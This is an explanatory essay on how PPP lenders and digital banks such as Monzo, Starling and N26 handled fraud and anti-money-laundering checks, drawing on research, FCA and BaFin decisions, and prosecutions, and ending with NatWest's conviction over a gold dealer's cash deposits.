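In the US government's pandemic loan programme for small businesses, a lender that approved a forged application usually kept its fee and taxpayers took the loss, whereas Knight Capital bore the losses from its own missing controls.

Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) in March 2020 to help small firms keep paying their staff. By May 2021, more than 5,000 private lenders had made almost $800 billion of these loans. The lenders included national and local banks as well as online lenders, often called fintechs, which take applications through websites and apps and have few or no branches.

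The Paycheck Protection Program allows a rare side-by-side comparison of lenders because they all offered the same product under the same rules. A loan equalled two and a half months of the borrower's payroll, and the government forgave it if the borrower spent the money mainly on wages. According to *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024), a lender had to collect the borrower's signed certifications, obtain evidence that the borrower had paid employees around 15 February 2020, confirm the payroll figure from documents, and follow the anti-money-laundering rules. It did not have to check whether the borrower could repay.

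Lenders initially earned a fee of 5% on loans of up to $350,000 and smaller percentages on larger loans. The government guaranteed the whole loan, even if the borrower turned out to be ineligible. At worst, the lender might have to return its fee.

### The signs of misreporting

Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, compared public PPP loan records with other databases to find inconsistent applications. They flagged any loan with at least one of four main warning signs. An earlier draft, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2021), explains the method in more detail.

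Companies must register with a state, so the researchers flagged those that did not appear in any register, had dissolved before the loan, or had registered after 15 February 2020, the date by which borrowers had to be in business. They also flagged private homes where several businesses had received loans in the same round. Fourteen businesses had each received a loan at one modest house near Chicago.

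The other two signs concern pay and jobs. Because a loan equalled two and a half months of payroll, a one-person business that borrowed $20,833 was claiming a salary of $100,000, the most the programme would cover. The researchers flagged loans where the implied pay was more than three times the average for that industry and area. They also compared PPP applications with applications to a separate relief scheme that paid $1,000 per employee, up to $10,000. Some borrowers had claimed ten employees there but only themselves in the PPP, where the number of jobs did not affect the size of the loan.

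Each sign could have an innocent cause, such as a misspelt company name. The researchers therefore tested the four signs against seven further measures, because honest mistakes should not keep turning up in the same loans. Griffin described several of these checks to a House subcommittee in 2022, in *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin*. Flagged loans bunched just below the $100,000 pay ceiling. About 39% of online lenders' loans were in excess of the number of businesses the Census Bureau had counted in the same industry and county. In Chicago, 938 borrowers described themselves as crop farmers and received exactly $20,000 each. Online lenders' borrowers were 3.4 times as likely as other borrowers to have a felony record, and flagged borrowers were also more likely to have one. In the draft, the researchers also checked for round numbers, which real payrolls seldom produce, and found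 the main signs more often in online loans that had them.

*Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, an article from the researchers' business school, Texas McCombs, reports that 12% of loans, worth $64 billion, had at least one of the four main signs. Among online lenders the rate was 23%. *We Are Not the Fraud Police* (2022), a congressional staff report from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, puts online lenders' share of all PPP loans at about 32%. Together these figures imply a rate of about 7% for banks and other traditional lenders.

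The gap in suspicious lending between online lenders and banks grew over time. Griffin and colleagues found that suspicious lending by online lenders was four times as high in 2021 as at the start of the programme, so haste in the first weeks of the pandemic cannot explain most of it.

Online lenders also differed greatly from one another. At ten large online lenders, more than a quarter of loans showed a sign of possible fraud. Square, which processes card payments for small shops, and Intuit, which sells accounting software, had some of the lowest rates of any lender. Both already held payment or payroll records for many of their customers. These two online lenders did better than most banks, so online lending alone cannot explain the high rates at the others.

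Not all the "online lenders" with high rates were new firms, either. Capital Plus was a small Texas mortgage lender that had long served Hispanic home buyers. In 2021 it took most of its PPP applications from Blueacorn and Womply, two companies with no history of lending, and relied on them for much of the checking. In such cases, a newcomer had designed the checks for loans made in an older lender's name.

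### Three objections

Lenders objected that a sign of misreporting is not proof of fraud. Before the draft came out, lawyers for two lenders wrote to the University of Texas attacking the draft's data and methods. The researchers agree that no single sign is proof. Between the draft and the later version, the share of loans with a main sign of misreporting fell from 17% to 12% for all loans and from 31% to 23% for online loans.

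The researchers argue that the signs of fraud overlap too much to be random errors. In their draft, 82% of the online lenders' flagged loans also had a second sign, compared with 47% of the traditional lenders'. Honest mistakes probably account for a larger share of the banks' flagged loans, so the true gap in fraud may be wider than the gap between 23% and 7%. The measures also miss a lot of fraud. For example, sole traders need not register as companies, so the registration check cannot catch invented ones.

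Griffin went further in his testimony, saying that online loans were 6.52 times as likely to be fraudulent. That figure appears to be the ratio for loans with a main sign of fraud and a second sign that supports it. Such loans are suspicious, but no one has established how many of them were fraudulent.

Online lenders also served different borrowers. In the draft, only 23% of their loans went to registered companies, compared with 66% of the banks' loans, and their average loan was $27,000, compared with $91,000 for the banks. Griffin and colleagues therefore compared loans of similar size, with the same number of jobs, in the same postal area, industry and type of business. The pay sign had appeared in 48% of the online loans to which it could apply and 10% of the banks', and this comparison reduced the difference from about 38 percentage points to 9.

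Differences in borrowers thus explain about three-quarters of the raw gap on that sign, which strongly supports the critics. But the adjustment may also remove some real differences between lenders. If fraud rings operated in particular neighbourhoods and sent their applications to the most careless lenders, comparing only loans within a neighbourhood would hide part of that carelessness. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2024) found evidence that fraud did spread between socially connected areas, which often used the same online lenders. The lenders themselves probably account for between 9 and 38 points of the gap on this sign.

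Statistical adjustments of this kind don't account for whether a borrower was already a customer. More than 90% of PPP lending by large banks went to previous clients, compared with 30% at online lenders, according to Federal Reserve survey figures in Future Nexus' *Study Blames Fintech for Bad Data in the PPP Program*, a critical article from a fintech newsletter. A bank that had held a firm's account for years had already carried out customer due diligence and could see wages leaving the account, while an online lender was often dealing with the applicant for the first time. Some of the banks' advantage therefore came from checks they had made before the pandemic, which would not have helped them with new customers.

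Another objection is that incentives, rather than missing procedures, explain the fraud. The Cato Institute's *Fintech Fraud or Federal Failure?* argues that the guarantee gave lenders no reason to look closely at applications. In December 2020 Congress changed the fee on loans of up to $50,000 from 5% to half the loan or $2,500, whichever was less, so the fee on a $5,000 loan rose from $250 to $2,500. In the draft, Griffin and colleagues estimated that online lenders' average fee rose from about 5% of the loan in 2020 to 20% in 2021.

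Banks worked under the same guarantee and fees, so these alone cannot explain why online lenders did worse. Griffin and colleagues point to what each had to lose. Banks had other business, a reputation and regulators that would remain after the programme ended, while several of the largest online lenders did little except PPP loans.

They also tested whether lenders learned from experience by turning away borrowers whose first loan looked suspicious. Traditional lenders were 1.8 percentage points less likely to make a second loan to such a borrower than to others. Online lenders were no less likely to lend to these borrowers again, and their lending grew fastest in the areas where signs of misreporting had been most common. This pattern is more consistent with online lenders ignoring fraud than with their being slow to learn how to detect it, although the data cannot show intent.

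### What the checks consisted of

The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-majority panel in the House of Representatives, obtained internal documents from several of these companies. It chose its first targets after press reports of fraud, and added Blueacorn and Womply because of the Griffin draft. It did not examine any large bank's checks in the same detail. Its findings therefore explain how some of the worst cases happened, but do not independently confirm that online lenders were worse than banks. The subcommittee was also keen to blame the Trump administration in its report.

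Blueacorn began in April 2020 solely to arrange PPP loans. It told lenders that it had its own fraud-detection software, but it mostly used four off-the-shelf products. One quizzed applicants about their own history, such as past addresses, and many failed. Within weeks Blueacorn made a different product its main identity check and gave the quiz only to people who failed that check or later aroused suspicion. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis treats this as a weakening of the control. The change might also have helped honest applicants, who can easily fail such quizzes.

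The instructions to Blueacorn's staff are harder to defend. People reviewed applications, but a contractor's staff were told to spend less than 30 seconds on each one. The written script told reviewers to accept a document if they suspected it was fake but were not certain. It told them to catch names like "Ronald McDonald", but not to flag odd lettering or missing watermarks on identity cards, or to compare driving licences with genuine examples online. Blueacorn had a specialist fraud team, but it saw only applications that reviewers or other sources had flagged.

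In the PCAOB's terms, this was a deficiency in design, because a reviewer who followed the script perfectly would still have passed a competent forgery. Many people were involved, and one manager said he had led a team of more than 200. A person looked at applications before the company sent the money, but in practice that person had neither the time nor the authority to stop a doubtful one.

Blueacorn could have afforded stronger fraud and eligibility checks. It collected about $1.08 billion in fees and spent $8.7 million on preventing fraud and $13.7 million on verifying eligibility. Together, that is about $13 for each of the 1.7 million applications, while its fees averaged almost $1,500 for each loan it sent to lenders. Blueacorn paid $666 million to a marketing firm run by members of its leadership.

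The lenders behind Blueacorn and Womply did little to check the two companies' work. Womply had assured one lender that it would pass on only complete applications from eligible borrowers, and several lenders limited their oversight to spot checks on a small share of files. Another lender later complained to Womply about "obvious fraudulent information". A Blueacorn supervisor recalled managers promising that the government would deal with any fraud the company missed. On paper, the programme had at least three layers of review, but people at each layer could assume that another was checking the applications.

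Kabbage provides better evidence for the incentive explanation because it was an established online lender that already had procedures for its ordinary loans. A risk manager told his team not to look at PPP fraud as they would fraud in Kabbage's own lending, since "the risk here is not ours". Between May and June 2020, the company cut the teams responsible for fraud reviews by about half. After American Express bought most of Kabbage that October, the remaining company funded tens of thousands of loans with one full-time anti-fraud employee. Like the trading firms that had the software to run pre-trade checks but left them out, Kabbage already knew how to check borrowers.

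Bluevine, another online lender, had high rates of fraud at first. Its partner, Celtic Bank, continuously monitored its controls and pushed it to add new software and manual reviews, after which fraud incidents fell steeply. Bluevine had the same fees and the same guarantee as the others, but it also had a federally regulated bank overseeing it. Even so, Bluevine's delays led Celtic to file some suspicious activity reports late.

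### What changed when small banks automated

Howell and colleagues studied how the same programme served honest borrowers who struggled to get a loan. They predicted business owners' race from names and locations and compared lenders with different levels of automation. Black-owned businesses received 26.5% of online lenders' loans, compared with 6.2% at the four largest banks and 3.3% at small banks, which relied most on manual work.

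Online lenders and banks differ in many ways, so the more useful test looks at small banks that automated during the programme by having an outside software provider process their applications. The researchers compared the change in these banks' lending with the change at similar banks that had not automated. Automation raised the share of loans going to Black-owned businesses by 6 percentage points, from 4.4% beforehand. Part of this increase came from making smaller loans and reaching new areas. For firms of the same size, location and type, the increase was 4.3 points, which still nearly doubled the earlier share.

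A separate test used Lendio, an online marketplace that sent about 280,000 completed applications to lenders more or less at random. Applicants could not choose the lender, so their preferences among lenders did not affect the result. Online lenders approved Black-owned and other businesses at the same rate, but at conventional lenders Black-owned businesses were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get the loan. The gap was larger in small banks' decisions.

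Because lenders had no credit risk to consider, Howell and colleagues conclude that bias by bank staff explains part of the difference. The effect of automation was also stronger in places with more racial prejudice. An employee who can stop an improper payment can also turn away a legitimate customer because of prejudice or overwork.

The study measured who received loans, so it does not show whether the small banks' new systems caught more or less fraud. The researchers tested whether higher fraud among Black-owned businesses, combined with stricter checks at small banks, could explain the pattern, and found no evidence that it did. Their main sample ends in February 2021, before suspicious lending by online lenders peaked, but they report similar results for the whole programme. One co-author works for Ocrolus, which sells document-analysis software to lenders and supplied some of the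 data.

This is more encouraging for established firms that add automation than the Blueacorn case is. The small banks automated processing but still had their existing customers, compliance staff and regulators, while Blueacorn had software without any of these.

### Prosecutions and settlements

By October 2022 federal prosecutors had charged about 1,850 people with pandemic-related fraud in some 1,200 cases, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Early cases involved online lenders disproportionately. *The Promise and Peril of Fintech Companies in Small Business Lending Programs*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, identified the lenders for 97 allegedly fraudulent loans. Seven online lenders and their partner banks had handled 48 of them, although they had made only 13% of PPP loans at that point. This evidence does not rely on Griffin's signs,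 but prosecutors tend to start with the crudest frauds, and the people behind those may have chosen the lenders that were easiest to borrow from.

The cases cover a tiny part of the suspected fraud. Griffin testified that prosecutors had pursued fewer than one in 10,000 of the loans his team flagged, while the government was forgiving more than 90% of them. In June 2023 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which ran the programme, estimated fraudulent loans at more than $200 billion across the PPP and a companion scheme.

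Few cases have concerned the lenders' own conduct. Prosperity Bank of Texas, a conventional bank, was the first lender to settle with the Justice Department under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. In 2022 it paid less than $19,000 over a single loan to an ineligible borrower. In May 2024 Kabbage, by then bankrupt, agreed to settlements giving the government claims of up to $120 million. The Justice Department alleged that Kabbage had inflated tens of thousands of loans and had removed steps from its earlier checking procedures to process more applications. These allegations match what the congressional staff had found, but they were settled without a trial.

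The clearest finding is the conviction of Blueacorn's co-founder, Stephanie Hockridge. A federal jury in Texas convicted her of conspiracy to commit wire fraud in June 2025, and a judge later sentenced her to ten years in prison. She and others had helped borrowers submit false applications in return for a share of the money. No reviewer's script would have stopped this, because the people in charge of the checks were taking part in the fraud. Congress has given prosecutors ten years from the date of an offence to bring PPP fraud charges, so new cases could appear until 2031.

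## Digital banks and their regulators, 2016 to 2026

In the pandemic loan programme, banks had an advantage over most online lenders because they already knew many of their borrowers. A new bank has to learn about each customer when the account opens. Several European banks founded in the 2010s made that step very quick, with no branches and an application that customers completed on a phone. Regulators later found that some of these banks had grown to millions of customers while knowing too little about them.

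Banks check new customers mainly to stop money laundering, which is passing the proceeds of crime through accounts to hide where they came from. UK rules on customer due diligence require a bank to confirm who the customer is and, where appropriate, to find out what the account is for and what payments to expect. If a customer poses a higher risk, the bank must look further, for example at the source of their wealth. These checks are preventive controls if the bank finishes them before the customer can move money. Afterwards the bank runs transaction monitoring, a detective control in which software flags unusual payments for staff to investigate.

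### Monzo's first four years

Monzo, a London bank that began with prepaid cards, received a restricted banking licence in August 2016 and full permissions in April 2017. The fullest record of its controls is *Final Notice* (2025), the decision in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the bank. Monzo settled, so no court tested the findings, but many of them come from reports that Monzo's staff and advisers wrote at the time.

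In 2016, before Monzo launched current accounts, an outside consultant reviewed its policies against money laundering and found them "adequate based on the size and complexity of the bank". That was probably a fair judgement of a small bank with a simple product, but Monzo grew from 590,000 customers in February 2018 to 5.8 million in February 2022. Its revenue rose from £2.7 million to £154 million over the same four years, and it moved into business accounts and expanded its lending.

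The FCA examined Monzo in November 2017 and wrote to it the next month. It had seen little evidence that Monzo tried to understand what new customers wanted an account for, and it asked how the bank's monitoring could produce meaningful results without that information. It had also seen evidence that customers could make payments before Monzo had finished its customer checks. Monzo replied in January 2018 that it would reconsider how much information to collect from new customers, but insisted that it completed its checks before any customer could transact.

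Monzo's money laundering reporting officer left in October 2018. Every UK bank must have one to oversee its defences against money laundering and decide which suspicions to report to the authorities. Other senior staff covered the role temporarily for about 18 months, until April 2020.

Monzo's compliance staff nevertheless kept finding the gap that the FCA had described. In December 2018 they reported that Monzo asked new customers nothing about their occupation or how they planned to use the account. In 2019 the reporting officer's function called the missing question about account use a particular concern, and another internal report called Monzo's approach a "regulatory breach". Monzo did not collect the information before August 2020. It had a second line of defence that repeatedly identified the problem, but the business did not act on the findings.

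In early 2019 Monzo also stopped verifying personal customers' home addresses and relied on a video selfie, which it compared with a photo identity document. It had found that about 20% of existing customers had failed the address check, and concluded that failing was not a reliable sign of criminality. But the failure rate was 47% among the customers it then considered higher risk.

Suppose one customer in 100 was higher risk. Of 10,000 applicants, 2,000 would fail the address check, and only 47 of those would be higher risk. Monzo was right that it could not reasonably turn away everyone who failed. But it could have used the result to decide which applicants to ask another question, since higher-risk customers were more than twice as likely to fail as the average customer.

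Monzo's policy was to serve only UK residents, but it could not enforce this without the address check. Applicants could give Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street and Monzo's own business address as their homes. Some customers gave a UK address and then ordered a replacement card to an address abroad. For most of this period, Monzo advertised on its website that it had no address check. The FCA accepted that dropping the check did not conflict with the guidance on the money-laundering rules.

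Monzo was slow to act on a warning about fraud among its customers. In a test in August 2018, it screened 69,685 of them against the database of Cifas, a service whose members share details of people linked to fraud, and 8.72% matched, which Cifas considers a high rate. Monzo's board did not approve joining Cifas until March 2020, and the bank began screening applicants that July, almost two years after the test. It later acknowledged that membership would have kept out many customers whose accounts it had to close.

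### Monitoring in place of questions

Monzo asked applicants for so little because it wanted them to be able to open and start using an account in few steps, and it expected its monitoring to catch anyone who misbehaved later. An internal review early in the period concluded that customers' transactions, and their links to other suspicious customers, were better signs of crime than checks at account opening alone. The argument has some force, because a criminal can lie about his job but eventually has to move the stolen money, and the bank sees every payment.

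The review rested partly on small samples, and it said that some findings needed more work. Monzo assumed that its customers would all use their accounts in much the same way, although its own monitoring had found that some used them for their salary, others as a second account and others for travel.

Software can flag a payment as unusual only by comparing it with what is normal. Suppose £4,000 arrives in an account from five strangers and leaves the same afternoon. This is alarming if the customer is a student with a part-time job, but it may be ordinary for a wedding photographer who collects deposits and pays for equipment. A bank that doesn't know which customer it has must apply the same threshold to both. Lowering that threshold catches more criminals but can give staff more alerts about honest customers than they can handle.

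An invented example shows how much the missing answer can matter. A bank has 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to money mules, people who pass on stolen money for criminals, sometimes without knowing it. The software raises an alert whenever a large sum arrives and leaves within a day. In one month, half of the mules and 2% of the honest customers trigger an alert. Staff receive 2,480 alerts, of which 500, or about one in five, concern mules.

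Now suppose the bank had asked every customer what the account was for. Suppose also that 90% of the honest customers who trigger the alert had given an answer that explains the payments, and that 100 of the 500 mules had lied well enough to pass. Staff would receive 598 alerts, and 400 of them, or two in three, would concern mules. The software would miss 100 mules it would otherwise have flagged, but staff would have four times as long to spend on each alert.

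The answers also help a bank decide whom to watch closely. Monzo gave every new personal customer a default rating of "No Identified Risk", and very few of its monitoring rules used the ratings.

Even a perfect alert comes only after stolen money has reached the account, and the money may have moved to another bank by the time an employee reads the alert. Monzo also relied on its monitoring without making it strong enough.

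In late 2019 an outside firm found that Monzo had no written procedure for investigating alerts and that people without enough training or experience were doing key tasks. The system did not show reviewers which payment had triggered an alert, so they had to work it out themselves. In the first half of 2019, 45% of alerts ended as "undecided", meaning the reviewer saw something unusual but could not explain a clear suspicion. One would expect this if reviewers did not know what was normal for the customer, though the lack of guidance must have contributed.

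A later outside reviewer re-examined 30 cases that Monzo's staff had not escalated and disagreed with the outcome of 14. In eight of them, staff should have recognised a genuine concern and passed it on. If the 30 were a fair sample, the true rate of disagreement was between 28% and 66% (a 95% confidence interval), and even 28% would be poor.

One human check formally remained, which was that senior managers had to approve accounts for politically exposed persons, such as ministers, whose position makes bribery a particular risk. But customers whom the screening flagged as possibly politically exposed could open an account and make payments while they waited for reviews, which were backlogged.

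By August 2020, outside data suggested that criminals had noticed the weaknesses in Monzo's controls. Monzo's accounts were receiving a larger share of reported fraudulent payments than its share of UK current accounts. The FCA gives no figures, and the data covered only participating firms, so the size of the excess is unknown.

### The ban on high-risk customers

In August 2020, at the FCA's request, Monzo accepted a formal restriction that banned it from opening accounts for high-risk customers. Monzo had no clear definition of a high-risk customer, so the restriction defined one in 19 conditions. The FCA also made Monzo appoint a "skilled person", an outside expert who reviews a firm and reports to the regulator.

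Between August 2020 and June 2022, Monzo opened 33,039 accounts in breach of the restriction, including 26,325 for high-risk customers. For the other 6,714, it did not take or document the extra steps the restriction required before accepting certain customers. Some of the mistakes were simple, such as not applying its new controls to applications already in progress when the restriction began, and accepting applications from devices that at least two other customers had used.

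Monzo also failed to apply some of the new controls, or applied them to incorrect information, in cases connected to 167,444 accounts. It estimates that this may have led it to accept 34,262 high-risk customers. This count partly overlaps with the breaches above.

After reporting its first breach of the restriction, Monzo told the FCA in February 2021 that it had found no systemic problem. More breaches came to light, and that summer Monzo found still more when it reviewed all its controls under the restriction. A law firm Monzo hired concluded that it had at times been unclear who was accountable for parts of the restriction. Some key employees had not known about the restriction, and some of those testing the new controls had not known what the controls had to achieve.

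The FCA fined Monzo £21.1 million in July 2025, after a 30% discount for settling early. The aggravating factors included the 2017 warning and the FCA's published penalties against older banks such as Barclays, which should have made the standard clear. The FCA's usual formula, based on revenue from the affected accounts, gave only £805,250 for breaking the ban. The FCA added £10 million before the discount because such breaches are hard to detect and a small fine might have persuaded other banks that growth was worth the risk.

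### The FCA's review of six challenger banks

In 2021, when the ban was already in force, the FCA examined the financial crime controls of six banks, including Monzo. It published its findings in *Financial crime controls at challenger banks* (2022). Challenger banks are retail banks that use newer technology to compete with the large high-street banks. The six were mostly digital banks, together had more than 8 million customers and made up over half of the relevant firms.

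The FCA chose fairly new banks that offered quick applications, so the six were not a random sample. It left out firms that held customers' money without a UK banking licence, such as Revolut at the time. It examined the same controls at all six banks but did not include any traditional banks in the review.

Most of the good practices involved technology. Banks identified customers with video selfies, photographs of passports and phone locations, and some looked for customers who managed their accounts from several devices. All six banks met the basic legal requirements for identifying customers. Some also screened applicants through Cifas, as Monzo did by then.

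The weaknesses were mostly gaps in the information the banks collected about customers. Most did not obtain a customer's income and occupation, and some had no customer risk assessment at all. Some skipped required checks at account opening and relied on monitoring to find risky customers later, as Monzo did. The FCA said that a bank must carry out the checks however good its monitoring is, and that poor checks make the monitoring worse. It also found that staff dismissed alerts for inconsistent or inadequate reasons, and that some banks had too few people to review alerts on time.

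The banks were also sending many more reports of suspicious activity to the National Crime Agency. They often sent them while closing the accounts of customers who did not fit their own policies, and the FCA concluded that the banks should not have accepted these customers. Many other reports concerned sums too small to interest the police, and some listed transactions without explaining why they were suspicious.

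The FCA saw only "limited differences" between the inherent crime risks of challenger banks and those of traditional banks. Inherent risk is the risk before any controls, and a current account is about equally useful to a money launderer at either kind of bank. If the FCA is right, a challenger bank can't blame a bad record on higher inherent risk.

The FCA's view seems to conflict with the government's 2020 assessment of money-laundering risks, which warned that fast account opening might attract criminals. The two are compatible if speed is treated as part of a bank's controls, since the bank chooses how many questions to ask applicants. The FCA gave no figures to support its view, so this is its judgement rather than a measured result.

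### Starling's restriction and its sanctions check

Starling, another digital bank in the review, received its licence in July 2016 and grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. In November 2018 its internal auditors found significant gaps in its controls against financial crime. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), Starling did not adequately convey these gaps to its board or to the FCA.

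In September 2021 Starling accepted a ban similar to Monzo's. The bank introduced human checks for some riskier applicants. For example, applications with identity documents from certain countries went to manual review, and senior managers had to approve politicians and their associates.

In July 2022 Starling discovered that an automated control had failed, allowing 294 people to open new accounts after the bank had closed their previous ones over crime concerns. It fixed the fault within a day but did not tell the FCA until late August. Its compliance staff then reviewed compliance with the whole restriction and by December had found thousands more accounts that breached it. The final count was 54,359 accounts for 49,183 customers.

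A consultancy hired by Starling found that senior managers disagreed about who was responsible for the ban. Nobody had told the engineers changing the software about the ban, and internal audit did not learn of it until late 2022. In a bank where software opens the accounts, a compliance officer's instruction has no effect until an engineer turns it into code. An engineer who doesn't know a rule's purpose would have difficulty noticing the cases it misses. The same would apply if AI agents did this work.

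Starling made about £900,000 from the customers it accepted in breach of the ban, or roughly £18 each. Its revenue in 2023 was £452.8 million, so carelessness explains the breaches better than a deliberate attempt to profit.

Starling's other failure concerned sanctions, the legal bans on dealing with people such as officials of hostile governments. UK banks screen customers against a government list of these people. Because of a configuration error dating from July 2017, Starling's software compared individual customers only with listed people who had UK citizenship or residence, who made up 39 of the 3,088 names. Starling had promised much wider screening in its written policy, so in the PCAOB's terms this was a deficiency in operation.

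Starling's compliance staff found the error in January 2023, when they noticed that the screening had produced no alerts about individual customers for seven months. Starling had no formal method for testing the system, either when it was installed or later. The FCA had pointed out in March 2021 that Starling was screening only against people with UK links and had given little reason for accepting the risk. After correcting the setting, Starling screened its 3.5 million customers again and got about 48,000 alerts. At least one person under sanctions had opened an account.

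When a control produces no alerts, only a test can show whether there is nothing to report or the control is broken. Starling could have tested its control by entering a few names that should have matched and checking for alerts. At Knight Capital, by contrast, the system sent 97 warnings that nobody read.

Starling had also kept some other settings from when it was small. It screened existing customers only once every 14 days and new ones only after their accounts were open. It also ran payments through a tool designed for customers' names. The FCA called the sanctions controls "shockingly lax", as quoted in the law firm Browne Jacobson's *Starling paying the price for failures in financial crime systems and controls*, and fined the bank £29.0 million.

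### Whether controls improved under supervision

Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings, apologised, and dated the failings to between December 2019 and November 2023. According to Retail Banker International, it also stressed that it had itself identified and reported the breaches of the ban. This is true, although the first report came a month late. But a bank can show that its failings are in the past only if someone has retested its controls.

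By the end of May 2023, Starling had automated daily checks on whether it was obeying the ban, and the number of accounts opened in breach fell sharply. In April 2024 it reported its first month with none, about two and a half years after the ban began. These figures come from Starling, but daily checks should find more breaches, so a change in counting is unlikely to explain the fall. Independent tests found that its customer screening was working effectively in November 2023 and its payment screening in March 2024. The ban was still in force when the FCA fined Starling in September 2024.

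Monzo hired many more people to work on financial crime. In early 2022 it completed a review of 217,000 existing customers and closed the accounts of 44,163, about one in five. It removed 326 of 449 high-risk business customers. These figures are evidence that Monzo was repairing its controls, but they also give an idea of how many unsuitable customers it had accepted.

The FCA lifted Monzo's restrictions in stages as the controls improved. From December 2021 it let Monzo use a new risk assessment on half of its new personal applicants, and from June 2023 on all of them. The skilled person reported in August 2024 that Monzo had fully met all but one of its recommendations, and Monzo met the last one that November. In February 2025 the FCA removed the remaining restrictions, four and a half years after imposing them.

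This is good evidence that Monzo's procedures improved, but weaker evidence that less criminal money passed through its accounts, because the FCA gives no later figure for Monzo's share of fraudulent payments.

The timing suggests that pressure from supervisors led the banks to fix their controls. Both had internal reports of serious gaps by the end of 2018, but neither fixed them until the FCA intervened more forcefully, at Monzo in 2020 and at Starling in 2021. Even then, the bans did not work until the banks began testing whether they were complying.

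### N26, Revolut and bunq

N26, a digital bank in Berlin, shows that fixing controls in one area does not guarantee good controls in another. In May 2021 the German regulator, BaFin, ordered it to fix its IT monitoring and customer due diligence, and appointed a special commissioner to monitor progress. The following month BaFin fined N26 €4.25 million for reporting suspicious transactions late. That October it limited the bank to 50,000 new customers a month to free resources for checking customers and monitoring payments (BaFin, *N26 Bank GmbH*, 2021). BaFin blamed the bank's rapid growth for shortcomings in its risk management.

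Compliance with a cap of 50,000 is easier to check than compliance with the British bans, because it only requires counting. Monzo had to use its own controls to work out which applicants were high risk, although those controls were the reason for the ban. But a cap also shuts out honest customers and does not stop the bank from filling its quota with criminals.

BaFin raised the cap to 60,000 in 2023 and lifted it from June 2024, as FinTech Futures reported in *N26 fined €9.2m by BaFin over late submission of suspected money laundering*. Compliance Week attributes the decision to improvements in N26's controls. BaFin's €9.2 million fine, announced days before the cap ended, was for late reports of suspected money laundering in 2022. N26 (2024) replied that it had invested more than €80 million in staff and technology to fight financial crime since 2022.

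In December 2025, BaFin appointed another special monitor at N26. A 2024 audit had found serious deficiencies in risk management, complaint handling and the organisation of lending, according to Banking Dive. BaFin demanded extra capital and banned N26 from new mortgage lending in the Netherlands. Most of these problems did not involve money laundering, so they do not prove that the earlier repairs had failed. By then N26 had spent hundreds of millions of euros on its controls, according to Bloomberg's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025), so spending seems to be a poor measure of the quality of controls.

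BaFin had identified about 40 serious deficiencies at N26, as Hesse reported in *N26 will für deutlich mehr Kunden zur Hausbank werden* (2026). Mike Dargan, N26's chief executive since April 2026, receives weekly reports on the work to fix them. In November 2026 he announced a plan to double N26's customers to at least 12 million by 2030, but would not say whether the special monitor was still in place.

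bunq, a Dutch digital bank, also paid a German fine in 2026. The amount was €28,000, and the offence concerned its reporting of account models and fee information, according to Hesse (2026), in *BaFin setzt Bußgelder gegen bunq und Wise fest*. It says nothing either way about bunq's defences against crime, though a simple tally of fines would count it alongside Monzo's. bunq was also considering an application for a UK banking licence, as Norman reported in *Bunq* (2026).

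Revolut, based in London, is far larger than any of these banks, with more than 80 million customers. It received its full UK banking licence in March 2026 after a five-year wait, according to Martin's *Revolut Secures Full UK Banking Licence After 5-Year Battle* (2026). By August it was moving its British customers to the new bank, according to Walker's *Revolut switches customers to bank accounts* (2026). By then it had also obtained a French licence, according to PYMNTS's *Revolut Secures French Banking License to Supercharge European Expansion* (2026). A licence means that a regulator judged the bank ready to operate, which is weaker evidence about its controls than a published test of them.

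The United States gave Revolut conditional approval for a national bank in September 2026. The bank still needs the consent of other federal regulators and plans to open in the first half of 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Revolut clears major US banking hurdle* (2026). The approval covers a full-service bank, but Revolut needs separate permission to offer four of its product lines. Advisers told American Banker that this condition was unlike those in other approvals, according to Lucy's *Revolut wins US charter with limits on four products* (2026). Regulators had let Monzo and Starling add products and customers, and restricted the two banks only after their controls had fallen behind.

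## Established banks over the same years

While Monzo and Starling were growing faster than their controls, older banks were breaking the same rules, despite having branches, relationship managers and decades of written procedures.

### NatWest and the gold dealer

In December 2021 the London judge Cockerill fined NatWest £264.8 million for failing to monitor one customer, a gold dealer called Fowler Oldfield. NatWest was the first bank to be criminally convicted under the UK's money-laundering regulations. *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) v National Westminster Bank Plc* (Cockerill, 2021) sets out facts that the bank and the prosecution had agreed.

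NatWest initially rejected Fowler Oldfield in 2011 as too risky. The relationship manager, who looked after the account, applied again with more information, and a specialist team approved the firm but rated it high risk and told the manager to follow the account closely. Fowler Oldfield expected to sell about £15 million of gold a year, and NatWest was not to handle any cash for it. Over the next five years the firm deposited about £365 million, including £264 million in cash. Most of the cash came after November 2013, when the firm abruptly switched from withdrawing cash to depositing it.

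Many people noticed Fowler Oldfield's deposits, some of which arrived in black bin bags that tore under the weight. Staff at a cash centre in Washington, in north-east England, saw large numbers of Scottish banknotes, some with the musty smell of long storage, and set up their own team to watch the deposits. The manager of the Basingstoke cash centre called it the most suspicious activity he had seen. Staff filed 11 internal reports, and the monitoring software raised 10 alerts. Other branches and cash centres reported nothing, including some that took in between £12 million and £43 million.

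The people who saw the cash could not close the account. The investigators who handled the reports could have pushed to close it, but they did not have the forms in which Fowler Oldfield had said how it would use the account. They relied on the relationship manager's explanations, which nobody checked against the payments. Many investigators worked in a new office with inexperienced staff, high turnover and a target of closing each alert within 30 days. The software learned from their decisions, so each alert they dismissed made another one less likely.

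*Can UK fintech get a grip on crime?* (Matsuda, 2025) quotes a lawyer who thinks older banks have an advantage in checking identity because they can meet customers in branches. This difference is probably real, but identity was not the problem at NatWest, which knew exactly who its customer was. Personal contact may even have done harm, because NatWest's barrister told the court that the relationship manager saw the customer often and may well have come to trust him.

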